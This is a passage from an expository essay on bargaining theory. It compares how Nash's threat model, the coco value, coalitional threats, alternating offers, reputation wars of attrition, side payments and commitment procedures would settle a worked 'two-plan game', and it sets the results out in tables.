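Now suppose player 1 commits to an act that she will carry out only if there is no agreement, and that would lower her own payoff by 1 and player 2's by 2. The disagreement point moves to (−1, −2), and the agreement moves from (6, 3) to (7.5, 2.25). The plans are the same as before, and player 1 never has to carry out the act. Player 2 may also have such an act, which would lower her own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 4. The table shows the agreement under each rule, depending on who has committed.

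| Rule | Neither: (0, 0) | Player 1 only: (−1, −2) | Player 2 only: (−4, −1) | Both: (−5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (7.5, 2.25) | (5, 3.5) | (6.5, 2.75) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5.33, 3.33) | (5.65, 3.17) | (5, 3.5) | (5.31, 3.34) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (4.67, 3.67) | (2, 5) | (2.67, 4.67) |
| Utilitarian | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |

Under the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, each player gains by committing, regardless of what the other does. When both commit, player 1 benefits under the Nash rule and player 2 under the egalitarian rule, while the two commitments almost cancel out under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Commitments have no effect under the utilitarian rule, which is one advantage it has over the others.

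If both players have committed and talks fail, they get (−5, −3) instead of (0, 0). The effect on what they can expect depends on how often talks fail. Suppose talks fail one time in five, regardless of commitments, and the players follow the Nash rule when talks succeed. They expect (4.8, 2.4) if neither commits and (4.2, 1.6) if both do. Both are worse off when both commit, but each still does better by committing, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true for any chance of failure between 1 in 11 and 1 in 3. Below 1 in 11, player 1 prefers exchanging threats to having none, so she has no reason to agree to ban them.

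### Nash's model of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations in which threats can play a role. His model has two stages, which work as follows:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat and binds herself to it. A threat can be any strategy in the original game, including a mixed one. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point.
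2. Each player then demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. If they are not, both players have to carry out their threats.

The second stage has many equilibria, because any efficient pair of demands that gives both players more than the disagreement point is an equilibrium. Nash chose among them by making the limit of what is feasible slightly uncertain, so that neither player can be sure whether a demand close to the limit will succeed. Each then has to weigh asking for a little more against the risk of losing her whole gain over the disagreement point. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium demands approach the pair given by the Nash rule.

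The players can therefore predict the agreement when they choose their threats. As the agreement is always efficient, whatever one player gains from a better pair of threats, the other loses. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, explain that this makes the choice of threats strictly competitive, and that Nash proved it has a single equilibrium payoff for each player. (They also show that the same division can emerge from bargaining over time between players who might be stubborn.)

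In the two-plan game, player 1's agreed payoff is 6 + 0.5·(d1 − 2·d2), so she wants d1 − 2·d2 to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. If we leave out the two harmful acts, this quantity depends on the plans they threaten to choose:

| | Player 2 threatens X | Player 2 threatens Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 threatens X | 4 | 0 |
| Player 1 threatens Y | 0 | −8 |

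Player 1 does better by threatening X, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does better by threatening Y. The threats clash, so Nash's model also gives a disagreement point of (0, 0) and an agreement of (6, 3). Player 1's harmful act adds 3 to the quantity, and player 2's subtracts 2. If both players use their harmful acts, the quantity equals 1 and player 1 gets 6.5.

Committing to an act helps a player only if the act would hurt the other player more than it hurts her. This comparison counts one unit of player 2's payoff as two of player 1's, which is the rate of exchange along the frontier. An act that lowers player 1's payoff by 2 and player 2's by 1 would therefore leave the agreed outcome unchanged.

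Nash also derived the result from axioms. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of cooperation between agents who have no causal contact, sets out the two axioms that deal with threats. The first says that a player never gains from having fewer possible threats. The second says that, for any given player, both players can always be limited to one threat each in some way that doesn't raise that player's payoff. When each player has only one possible threat, the ordinary Nash rule applies.

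The two-plan game shows how these axioms work together. Suppose player 1's only threat is to insist on X and carry out her harmful act. The Nash rule then gives her at least 6.5, whichever single threat player 2 is left with. By the second axiom, player 1 must still get at least 6.5 when player 2 has all of player 2's threats. By the first axiom, restoring player 1's other threats cannot lower this amount. The same argument guarantees player 2 at least 2.75, and (6.5, 2.75) is the only point on the frontier that meets both minimums.

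Even when the axioms hold, a player can end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which the players would get (3, 3) without contracts. Player 2 can bind herself to an action that lowers player 1's payoff by 6 and her own by 1, which makes the disagreement point (−3, 2). The relevant part of the frontier lies on the same line as in the two-plan game, so player 1 gets 6 − 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 and player 2 gets 4.75. Player 1 cannot avoid this loss by refusing to bargain, because player 2 will then carry out the threat.

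This works only if player 2 can bind herself. If talks failed and she were free to choose, she would not give up 1 unit just to hurt player 1. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* therefore doubts that Nash's threats suit bargaining between humans who can't make such commitments credible. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcement is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly. Observable contracts remove the problem even in a single meeting, provided nobody can secretly renegotiate them. These contracts make (3, 3) possible in a prisoner's dilemma, but they also make threats believable when carrying them out would hurt the player who made them.

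### Whether players would choose to bind themselves

Nash's model requires each player to commit to a threat. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, made commitment voluntary in three ways. A player who declines to commit can choose her action after bargaining fails. With two players, all three versions give essentially the same result as Nash's.

The two-plan game shows why. Suppose player 1 has committed to X and her harmful act, and player 2 has committed to nothing. If talks fail, player 2 will go along with X, since that is better for her than a mismatch. The disagreement point is then (7, 0), and the Nash rule gives player 1 as much as it can, for a result of (8, 2). Declining to make threats therefore does not protect player 2 from player 1's. If she instead commits to Y and her own harmful act, her payoff rises to 2.75.

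With three players, whether Nash's result holds depends on what the players know when they choose their threats. It still holds in one of Mao's versions. For the other two, Mao gives a three-player example in which not everyone commits in equilibrium. The example in *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* depends on the players announcing whether they will commit before anyone chooses a threat. If they choose their threats without knowing who else has committed, the difference from Nash's result disappears.

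A likely reason is that an announcement can change whom the other two players threaten. With only two players, their interests in the choice of threats are exactly opposed, so player 1 has nothing to gain by making player 2 feel safer. With three, a player who is visibly uncommitted might lead the other two to mainly threaten each other. Anyone writing a contract for three or more parties should therefore decide both what each party's commitments may contain and when they become visible.

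### Splitting a game into a shared part and a contest

The Nash and egalitarian rules give the same division when the players can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the other major bargaining and arbitration solutions also give this division, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

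The calculation splits the game into a shared part and a contest. In the shared part, both players get the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the contest, each gets half the difference between her own payoff and the other player's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's payoffs in the two parts add up to her original payoff. A player's value is the best result in the shared part plus what she can guarantee herself in the contest.

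Kalai and Kalai give the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Player 1 earns $3 per customer and player 2 earns $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 in total if player 1 worked at the beach and player 2 at the airport, so the shared part is worth $340 to each. In the contest both would choose the beach, where player 1 earns $200 more than player 2. Half of that difference, $100, is added to player 1's share and subtracted from player 2's, which gives values of $440 and $240. To reach them, player 1 earns $600 at the beach and pays player 2 $160 to work at the airport, where player 2 earns another $80.

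The players don't have to play the contest, which only determines how they divide their earnings. But it gives a player a larger share for being able to harm the other. Suppose player 1 could also spread rumours about player 2's hot dogs, which would cost player 1 $10 and player 2 $50. Player 1's advantage in the contest would grow by $40, so her value would rise to $460 and player 2's would fall to $220. The most they could earn together would still be $680.

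One axiom behind the coco value is that an extra strategy can never lower a player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend this by arguing that an arbiter should reward players, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options, since this maximises the total. That defence works for options that help to increase the total, but the rumours don't help to increase it. An arbiter could satisfy the axiom by ignoring the rumours, but the coco value pays player 1 $20 for them.

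The two-plan game has no payments, but its frontier is a straight line, so lotteries between X and Y can take their place. If we double player 2's payoffs, the shared part is worth 6 to each player. The contest is worth nothing to either player without the harmful acts, and 0.5 to player 1 with them. In the original units, the payoffs are therefore (6, 3) without the harmful acts and (6.5, 2.75) with them, the same as in Nash's model.

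*Cooperative strategic games* (2021) develops a value for larger games that coincides with the coco value for two players, and credits Nash with the key idea. The essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes how contests of this kind work with more players. The players split into two coalitions, and each tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A coalition does well if it can lower the other side's utility while losing little of its own.

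### Groups that can leave

Coalitions can also put pressure on the other players by leaving and cooperating among themselves. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, call this a threat, by which they mean only what a group can get for its own members, not any harm to the players left behind.

Under the Nash rule, even a small improvement in a player's disagreement payoff gives her a better agreement. Ray and Vohra's main result is that, under their axioms, a coalition's options work differently. The options rule out any agreement the coalition would reject and have no other effect on the rule.

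In one of their examples, three players can share 1 unit, players 1 and 2 could get 0.8 without player 3, and any other pair or single player gets nothing without a full agreement. The plain Nash rule gives everyone a third, which players 1 and 2 would both reject because they could leave and take 0.4 each. Giving one of them 0.4 is enough to keep them from leaving together, so the rule then picks (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If we instead subtracted 0.4 from the payoffs of players 1 and 2, as we would with disagreement payoffs, they would get about 0.47 each and player 3 only 0.07.

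The result assumes that the pair would divide its 0.8 by the same rule as the whole group. If the pair could threaten to divide it in any way, players 1 and 2 would have to get at least 0.8 between them, and the outcome would be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Ray and Vohra reject this because it would give the pair a freedom the whole group does not have.

For individuals, they leave open whether an outside option should count as a disagreement payoff. They cite experiments by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton from 1989 that support treating it only as a limit. Suppose player 1 in the two-plan game could abandon the talks and get 3 on her own, leaving player 2 with nothing. If 3 is her disagreement payoff, the Nash rule gives her 7.5. If it is only a limit, she still gets 6, because she would never leave an agreement worth 6 for an option worth 3. Under this treatment, an outside option worth 7 would raise her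 payoff only to 7.

This suggests treating harmful acts as outside options. Player 1's act would leave her with −1, which is worse for her than any agreement on the frontier, so it would have no effect as an outside option. But player 2 can treat the act this way only while player 1 is free not to do it. Once player 1 has bound herself to the act, it is what will happen if they don't agree.

### What each baseline rewards

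The players or their arbitrator may want to calculate the agreement from a fixed baseline, whatever the two sides have committed to. At least four baselines are possible. The table shows how each applies to the two-plan game when both harmful acts are available.

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Agreement under the Nash rule | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play without contracts | (8, 2), (2, 5) or (1.6, 1.43) | (8, 2), (2, 5) or (5.37, 3.31) | Being expected to get one's way |
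| Security levels | (−2.4, −0.57) | (5.37, 3.31) | Power to harm, at any cost to oneself |
| Chosen threats | (−5, −3) | (6.5, 2.75) | Power to harm cheaply |
| No acts done only to harm | (0, 0) | (6, 3) | Having little to lose if the plans clash |

The most natural choice for the no-agreement outcome seems to be how the players would act without contracts, since a contract should improve on what would have happened anyway. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* finds this choice plausible for the games it studies, where each agent's best action does not depend on the others' and the equilibrium is essentially unique. It also works in fight-or-relinquish, where both players would fight and get 2 each, so the Nash rule gives (5, 5). But it does not settle the two-plan game, which has three equilibria. If player 1 says that they would have ended up at X and player 2 says Y, they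 are repeating their original disagreement.

This baseline also has a problem when there are more than two players. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that in some games, every agreement that no coalition would want to leave makes somebody worse off than she would be without any agreement. This could happen if, for example, two players team up and stop doing something that benefited the third. She then can't keep her old payoff, even though nobody has threatened her.

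Security levels are unique, and players can calculate them without predicting each other's behaviour. But they assume that the other side will do as much harm as it can, however much it loses by doing so. If only player 1 had a harmful act, player 2's security level would fall from 1.43 to −0.57, and the agreement would be (7.37, 2.31), even if player 1 lost 20 units by carrying out the act instead of 1. In the table, the acts don't change the agreement only because the harms they do happen to balance at the frontier's rate of exchange.

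Chosen threats at least reflect this cost, and they are a reasonable prediction because they describe what players who can bind themselves have an incentive to do. They are harder to recommend, because they encourage both players to acquire better ways of hurting each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* objects that they can lead to coerced agreements. It argues that rational agents should refuse to give in, and so should not measure their gains from a point that the other side has created by a threat.

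### Defining a baseline without threats

To exclude acts done only to harm, the players need a way to recognise them. One possible test is whether a player would still take the action if it could not influence the bargaining. Both harmful acts fail this test, since each would then only leave the player who carries it out worse off.

However, insisting on one's own plan may fail this test too. If player 2 is going to choose Y, player 1 gets 2 by choosing Y and nothing by choosing X, so her only reason to insist on X is to make player 2 give way. Player 2 insists on Y for the same reason. The point (0, 0) is therefore arguably the result of two threats. If the players exclude these threats as well, they are left with the game without contracts, which has three equilibria.

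*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) proposes instead that if the players fail to agree, they select one of themselves at random, and she picks whichever efficient bargain she likes. In the two-plan game, this gives X or Y with equal chances, for expected payoffs of (5, 3.5). These payoffs are on the frontier, so the players have nothing left to gain from an agreement. The procedure doesn't reward harm, but it does reward extreme preferences. If there were a third plan paying (10, 1), player 1 would choose it whenever she was selected, and the expected payoffs would be (6, 3). The players would also have to make sure the loser of the draw cooperates.

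Players can also alter a harmful act so that it passes the test. Suppose player 1 finds a version of her act that gives her 0.1 instead of −1 and still gives player 2 −2. She would do this version for the gain alone, so it passes. The disagreement point becomes (0.1, −2), and the Nash rule gives her plan X with certainty. A baseline that excludes only purely harmful acts would therefore give player 1 a strong incentive to make her harmful act slightly profitable.

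A very strict test has the opposite problem. Suppose player 1 owns the only bridge across a river and charges player 2 a toll. Once the bridge is built, keeping the gate shut gains player 1 nothing, so a strict test would count it as harm. Player 2 could then cross for free at the disagreement point and would have no reason to pay, and nobody would build a bridge on those terms. Excluding refusals to help therefore requires some view about what each side is entitled to.

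For these reasons, I doubt that any general definition will settle every case.

 

The players can still write a specific baseline into their contracts. In the two-plan game, the candidates without added harm range only from (5, 3.5) to (6, 3), apart from the two that assume one side's favourite plan. Both contracts could name (0, 0), list the harmful acts the players know about, and state that no later commitment to such an act changes the calculation.

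Whether player 2 can keep to this depends on who commits first. If player 2's delegate has visibly bound itself to accept nothing worse than the (6, 3) lottery, player 1 gets 6 by agreeing and −1 by demanding 7.5 and carrying out the threat, so she does better by agreeing. But if player 1 has already bound herself to the demand and the threat, player 2 gets 2.25 by giving in and −2 by holding to the baseline. If both bind themselves before seeing what the other has done, the talks fail and they get (−1, −2).

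## Making and answering contract offers

Players can make each other offers even if they haven't agreed on a selection rule or a baseline. An offer is a proposed contract that binds both players once the recipient accepts it. The contract they sign depends largely on the bargaining procedure, because a player will accept a poor offer if refusing would leave her with even less.

### A single final offer

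Suppose player 1 can make one offer in the two-plan game, and both players get nothing if player 2 rejects it. Player 2 does better by accepting any point on the frontier than by rejecting it, so player 1 proposes plan X and they get (8, 2). If player 2 makes the only offer, she proposes plan Y and they get (2, 5). In each case the proposer gets her favourite plan, and the other player gets 2 only because that plan happens to give her 2.

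Player 1's advantage disappears if player 2 loses nothing by rejecting the offer. Suppose that after a rejection the players would play the two-plan game without contracts, and both expect to choose Y. Player 2 will reject X because she expects to get 5 by refusing, and player 1 can get at most 2. Player 2 could also visibly bind her delegate in advance to accept nothing below 5. A player who wants to profit from a final offer therefore has to make sure that it really is final and that the other side hasn't already committed to refusing it.

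### Taking turns

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure with no final offer. Player 1 makes an offer, player 2 either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round, and they alternate until one accepts. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of any agreement by 10 per cent for both players.

Each player should offer the other exactly what the other could get by waiting one round. Let a be player 1's payoff from her own offer and b her payoff from player 2's offer. Player 1 will accept b if it equals 0.9a. Player 2 gets 6 − 0.5a from player 1's offer and will accept if this equals 0.9 times the 6 − 0.5b she could get by proposing next. These two conditions give a = 6.32 and b = 5.68. Player 1 opens with (6.32, 2.84), and player 2 accepts immediately. If player 2 had opened, they would have agreed on (5.68, 3.16).

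More generally, if an agreement keeps a fraction δ of its value after each round, player 1's opening offer gives her 12/(1 + δ), as long as δ is at least ½. This approaches 6 as δ approaches 1. The limit is the Nash result because the two players' offers always have the same product of payoffs (17.95 in the example) and lie on either side of (6, 3), where the product is largest. As less value is lost to delay, both offers move toward that point.

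The economist Rasmusen has a different model with a similar intuition. Being tough can cause the talks to break down, and a player with a larger share would lose more if they did, so she has less reason to be tough. In the model, this leads to an equal split.

Changing the details of the procedure can move the result far from (6, 3). Suppose rounds are very short and delay reduces player 1's payoff at twice the percentage rate of player 2's. The result is then (4, 4). If player 2's payoff shrinks at twice the rate of player 1's instead, the result is (8, 2). The weighted Nash rule gives these same points when player 1's weight is 1/3 and 2/3, respectively, so relative patience is one possible source of the weights.

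A deadline also matters, because it creates a final offer. With a 10 per cent loss per round and player 1 going first, a limit of ten rounds means that player 2 makes the last offer, and player 1 gets only 4.89. With eleven rounds, player 1 makes the last offer and gets 6.90. In both cases the players agree in the first round, but the terms depend on who would make the offer in the last round. Anyone who writes a deadline into a bargaining procedure should therefore check who that is.

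Tossing a fair coin to pick the proposer in every round can remove the advantage of going first. Suppose each rejection carries a 10 per cent chance that talks end and both players get nothing. Player 1 would then propose (6.6, 2.7) and player 2 would propose (5.4, 3.3), so the expected payoffs would be (6, 3).

In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell analyse bargaining among any number of players. Their model gives the Nash result when only the whole group can gain by agreeing. When smaller groups can also cooperate and the players can pay each other, it gives the Shapley value. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on joining the group, taken over all the orders in which the members could join.

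Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, add commitments to threats, inspired by Nash's model of threats. They call this the proposer-commitment procedure and again find links to the Shapley value when payoffs are transferable.

The coin-toss procedure for the two-plan game can show how threats might enter the bargaining. Suppose each proposer names a strategy she must play if talks end, and the other player then chooses her best reply. Since nobody rejects an offer in equilibrium, a proposer can name the strategy that hurts the other player most, regardless of how playing it would affect her own payoff. The security levels then replace (0, 0), and the expected agreement moves to (5.37, 3.31).

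### Offers made while the game goes on

In the bargaining described so far, the players receive nothing until they agree. But two countries negotiating a pollution treaty, for example, affect each other through their separate policies before they agree. Abreu and Pearce note that such bargaining can have many equilibria, even when the players take turns and know everything about each other, and that agreement comes late in many of these equilibria.

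In their 2007 model, two players play the same game in every round while they bargain. In each round, each player chooses an action and names a demand. If player 1 demands 6 in the two-plan game, she is offering a contract worth (6, 3) for the rest of the game. Either player can accept the other's offer at any time, and until then both get the payoffs from their current actions.

If both players are known to be rational, any efficient division that gives them at least their security levels can be an equilibrium. Suppose both expect (5, 3.5). If player 2 asks for more, both now expect (8, 2), and player 2 gives in. If player 1 asks for more, both expect (2, 5) instead. So neither has a reason to ask for more, and the same reasoning can support any other such division.

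Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is stubborn. A stubborn player follows a fixed posture, such as demanding 6, accepting nothing less and choosing X until the other side gives in. Both players announce a posture at the start. Stubborn players announce theirs truthfully, and ordinary players choose one to imitate. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

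Suppose player 1 demands 6 and plays X, while player 2 demands 4 and plays Y. They get nothing while they wait. Player 1 is offering player 2 a payoff of 3, and player 2 is offering player 1 a payoff of 4. The war of attrition then works as follows:

1. Player 2 loses interest on 3 units by waiting, and she gains 1 extra unit if player 1 concedes. If the interest rate is r, she is willing to wait only if player 1 concedes at a rate of at least 3r.
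2. Player 1 loses interest on 4 units by waiting and stands to gain 2, so she needs player 2 to concede at a rate of 2r. In equilibrium, both concede at exactly these rates, which leaves each of them indifferent between waiting and giving in.
3. Since an ordinary player 1 would concede faster, player 1's refusal to concede is stronger evidence that she is stubborn. If each player initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other is stubborn, player 2 will be certain about player 1 after 2.3/r units of time, while player 1 will need 3.5/r to be certain about player 2.
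4. An ordinary player has no reason to wait once she is certain that the other is stubborn, so in equilibrium both have to become certain at the same time. This is possible only if player 2 concedes at the very beginning with a probability of 90 per cent. If she doesn't, player 1's estimate that she is stubborn jumps to 1 in 100, and the two then reach certainty together.

Player 1 therefore expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8. If the initial chance of stubbornness is one in a million, player 2 concedes immediately with 99 per cent probability, and player 1 expects 5.98.

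In this example, player 1 has the advantage because her offer is more generous. When a mismatch gives both players nothing, player 1 wins the war of attrition if twice what she offers player 2 is more than what player 2 offers her. If player 1 demands 6, she offers 3, and twice that is more than player 2 could offer without meeting her demand. Player 2 is equally safe if she demands 3. Demanding more than these amounts is risky. If player 1 demands 7 and player 2 demands 3, player 1 concedes at the start with a probability of 68 per cent when each player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stubborn.

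The payoffs during the wait matter too. An act that hurts player 2 makes waiting worse for her, which gives player 1 an advantage as long as the act hurts player 1 relatively little. The same comparison determines which threats are worthwhile in Nash's model, and Abreu and Pearce prove that both players' payoffs approach Nash's solution with threats as the chance of stubbornness shrinks. In the two-plan game, that solution is (6, 3), or (6.5, 2.75) if the players can use the two harmful acts from before while they wait.

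Abreu and Pearce also consider elaborate postures, in which a player might become more aggressive over time, set deadlines or react to the other side's offers. An ordinary player gains almost nothing by imitating these instead of always demanding her share under Nash's solution and carrying out the corresponding threat until she gets it.

The result depends on binding contracts, because a player who accepts one knows exactly what she will get. Without contracts, two players who reveal that they are ordinary again face a game with many equilibria. The proof also requires that each player's possible stubborn postures include the one Nash's theory recommends, and that the two players' chances of being stubborn stay in proportion as they shrink. In the example above, if player 1's chance were one in a million and player 2's were one in a thousand, player 1 would concede immediately with 97 per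 cent probability.

In 2015, Abreu and Pearce applied similar reasoning to Nash's original two-stage model. They formalised a suggestion Nash had made but not pursued about choosing among the equilibria. They used the same approach for repeated games with contracts, and noted that it extends to games whose circumstances change over time.

### Stubborn players who might be soft

The 2007 model assumes that, from the start, everybody can tell different kinds of stubborn player apart. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, drops this assumption and finds that the prediction fails.

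Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. A stubborn player is aggressive in every round and never accepts less than 1. If this is the only kind of stubborn player, two ordinary players each get 1, however rare stubborn players are.

Now suppose that nine out of ten players who start out this way are soft. They make the same demand and take the same actions as the stubborn ones, but they eventually accept any offer that leaves them no worse off than getting nothing. Player 2 can accept a payoff of 1 immediately, or demand 2 and hope that player 1 is soft. Wolitzky chooses the rate at which soft players give in so that both options are worth 1 to player 2. She is therefore willing to hold out until every soft player would have conceded, which takes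 2.3/r units of time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, that is 46 years.

An ordinary player 1 who imitates a stubborn player has to wait just as long, and the payoff of 1 she eventually gets is worth only 0.1 at the start. She would rather reveal that she is ordinary and accept any division that gives her more than 0.1. The same is true of player 2, so any division of the 2 units that gives both players more than 0.1 can be an equilibrium. A larger proportion of soft players widens this range.

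Wolitzky proves a similar result for repeated games with contracts in general. The result requires a substantial proportion of soft players among those who seem stubborn, so a few soft players would not be enough to overturn Abreu and Pearce's prediction. But someone who knows only that stubborn players exist, and not how many soft ones there are, can't rule out any efficient division that gives both players more than their security levels.

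The key assumption is therefore that players truthfully announce their postures at the start, so an ordinary player who imitates a stubborn one never looks soft. Whether this is realistic for delegates depends on how much of their contracts the other side can read. If player 2 can read the whole contract, she will notice any clause that tells player 1's delegate to give in later. But she will also see whether the delegate is really bound, so there will be no reputation to build and no war of attrition. Abreu and Pearce's prediction fits an intermediate case, where player 2 can rule out hidden concessions but can't verify that the delegate is bound. With fully readable contracts, the order in which the players sign becomes more important.

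### Offers to pay for actions

A player can also offer to pay the other for choosing a particular action. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that such offers often fail to lead to efficient outcomes, even though a player who benefits from an action can compensate the one who takes it. This is true even when promises are binding, contracts cost nothing and everyone knows the payoffs.

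In their model, both players simultaneously announce what they will pay each other for each combination of actions, then play the game. In one example, the players choose whether to contribute to a shared project. Each gets 2 if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, she loses 1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute, and the payments cancel out.

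But player 1 can do better by promising slightly more than 1 for each contribution, including her own. Player 2 still contributes, and player 1 no longer does. Player 1's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3, while player 2 gets almost nothing. Since player 2 has a similar option, the efficient promises are not an equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as what she could secure if she were the only player who could offer payments. With two players who don't randomise over their promises, an outcome can be an equilibrium only if both get at least their solo payoffs. In the project example, both solo payoffs are 3, but the players can get at most 4 in total, so no outcome meets this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma from the divorce example, the solo payoffs are also 3, but mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it can be an equilibrium.

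Suppose the players in the two-plan game could pay each other in units of payoff. Player 1 could promise to pay player 2 slightly more than 5 if player 1 chooses Y and player 2 chooses X. Player 2 would then do better by choosing X whatever player 1 did, so both would choose X, and player 1 would get 8 without paying anything. Player 2 could secure 5 with a similar promise. These solo payoffs add up to 13, but the largest available total is 10, so neither plan can be an equilibrium with fixed promises. If both players make these promises, the promises mostly cancel out and the original conflict between X and Y remains.

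The problem is much smaller with three or more players. Player 1 can rule out one of her own actions by promising each of the others a large payment if she takes it, and no single player can afford to refund all the payments. The original game's equilibria survive if nobody randomises in them. Two players can use this by adding a third party who has no stake in the game and only holds their deposits. In the two-plan game, this makes both X and Y possible again but doesn't determine which one occurs.

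Jackson and Wilkie think the results would be much the same if the players made their promises in turn, as long as each could respond to the other. But *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating promises allow more of a certain kind of efficiency than simultaneous ones. Jackson and Wilkie also suggest letting the players sign a joint contract that forbids further contracts between them, so that no player could use a later promise to undo their agreement.

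### Procedures that guarantee efficiency

Another approach is to design the procedure so that the players reach an efficient outcome, whichever one it is. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) imagines a planner who wants efficiency but does not know the details of the game. The planner sets a maximum number of rounds. In each round, the players announce in a fixed order which strategies they will commit to, then vote on the whole set. If everyone accepts, the commitments become binding. Otherwise, the players move to the next round, and if every round fails, they play the game without commitments.

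Adding a round at the beginning cannot hurt anyone, because any player can veto the proposal and get what she would have had with one round fewer. If that outcome would be inefficient, the players can use the extra round to adopt commitments that are better for everybody. A finite game has only so many outcomes, so these improvements have to stop, and they can stop only at an efficient outcome. Xiong shows that one more round than the number of possible outcomes is always enough. If no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes when another player prefers one of them, every equilibrium without empty threats is efficient; otherwise, at least one such equilibrium is.

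This result applies to games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. For games with simultaneous moves, Xiong gets the same guarantee by adding a severe penalty for everybody if all rounds fail. In the two-plan game, the player who announces first then gets her favourite plan. If player 1 commits to X, player 2 can only match her or cause a mismatch, so they get (8, 2). With the order reversed, they get (2, 5). Both outcomes are efficient, but the planner decides which player benefits by choosing the order.

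Secret renegotiation can undermine a commitment, but renegotiating early enough can improve efficiency. Merzoni studies two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can coordinate on any profits at least as high as those they would get without renegotiation. The possible outcomes include the highest joint profit but also many less efficient ones, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

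### Costly commitments and precedents

Most of these procedures assume that making a commitment doesn't directly reduce a player's payoff. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies a model in which two players divide a new unit of some good in every period, and committing directly reduces a player's payoff by a small amount.

In each period, both players decide at the same time whether to stay flexible or commit to demanding at least half of that period's good. If only one commits, the committed player gets what she demanded and the other gets the rest. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole good, they destroy it. If both stay flexible, they divide it according to the status quo, which is the division they used the last time they managed to divide a good.

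In a single period, no player would commit to a moderate demand. Committing to the status quo or less is worse for her than staying flexible, which doesn't reduce her payoff. Committing to three quarters, for example, is worse than choosing at random between demanding everything, with probability three quarters, and staying flexible.

The result can be very wasteful. Suppose each player's payoff is the square root of her share, the status quo is an equal split, and committing costs 0.01. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each demands everything 97 per cent of the time, and they destroy the good 93 per cent of the time. Their expected payoffs are about 0.02, compared with 0.71 from an equal split. Raising the cost of commitment to 0.1 would reduce the rate of destruction to 43 per cent and raise their payoffs to 0.24. Cheap commitments therefore make conflict more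 likely here. (There are also equilibria in which one player demands everything and the other stays flexible, so they destroy nothing.)

Repeated bargaining can prevent this waste if each division sets a precedent. Pei's main result is that patient players with a low cost of commitment have equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who stayed flexible would avoid that cost, but if the other happened to demand everything in that period, she would get nothing, and this division would become the new status quo. If she had committed to half, she would lose only that period's good and keep the equal split as the precedent. A very small chance of a greedy demand is therefore enough to make both players commit to half.

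With the same payoffs, a cost of 0.01 and players who value each period's payoff 1 per cent less than the previous one's, each player commits to half about 97.6 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 2.4 per cent of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. Each player's payoff is about 0.70, almost as good as an equal split without any costs.

This result holds only if the players' own agreements determine the status quo. If outside events determine it, the players behave as they would in a single period, and their commitments can again prevent agreement most of the time. Precedents also do not guarantee efficiency. Pei mentions other equilibria in which the players destroy most of the good once the status quo gives everything to one of them. The players in this model are in identical positions, so an equal split is an obvious target, but it is less clear which precedent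 they would defend in the two-plan game.

### How the procedures compare

The outcomes in the table are for the two-plan game unless it names another setting.

| Procedure | Outcome | Does it select one point? | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer, with (0, 0) after a rejection | (8, 2) or (2, 5) | Yes | The proposer |
| Alternating offers with equal patience and no deadline | Close to (6, 3) | Yes | The first proposer, slightly |
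| Alternating offers with unequal patience | From (8, 2) to (2, 5) | Yes | The more patient player |
| A coin toss for proposer in each round | (6, 3) on average | Yes | Neither through the order of offers |
| Contracts in a repeated game, with postures announced truthfully (Abreu and Pearce) | Close to (6, 3), or (6.5, 2.75) with the harmful acts | Yes | Whoever can harm the other cheaply |
| The same, with many soft players who look stubborn (Wolitzky) | Almost any efficient point above the security levels | No | Whoever the players' expectations favour |
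| Side payments between two players (Jackson and Wilkie) | Neither plan is an equilibrium with fixed promises | No | Neither reliably |
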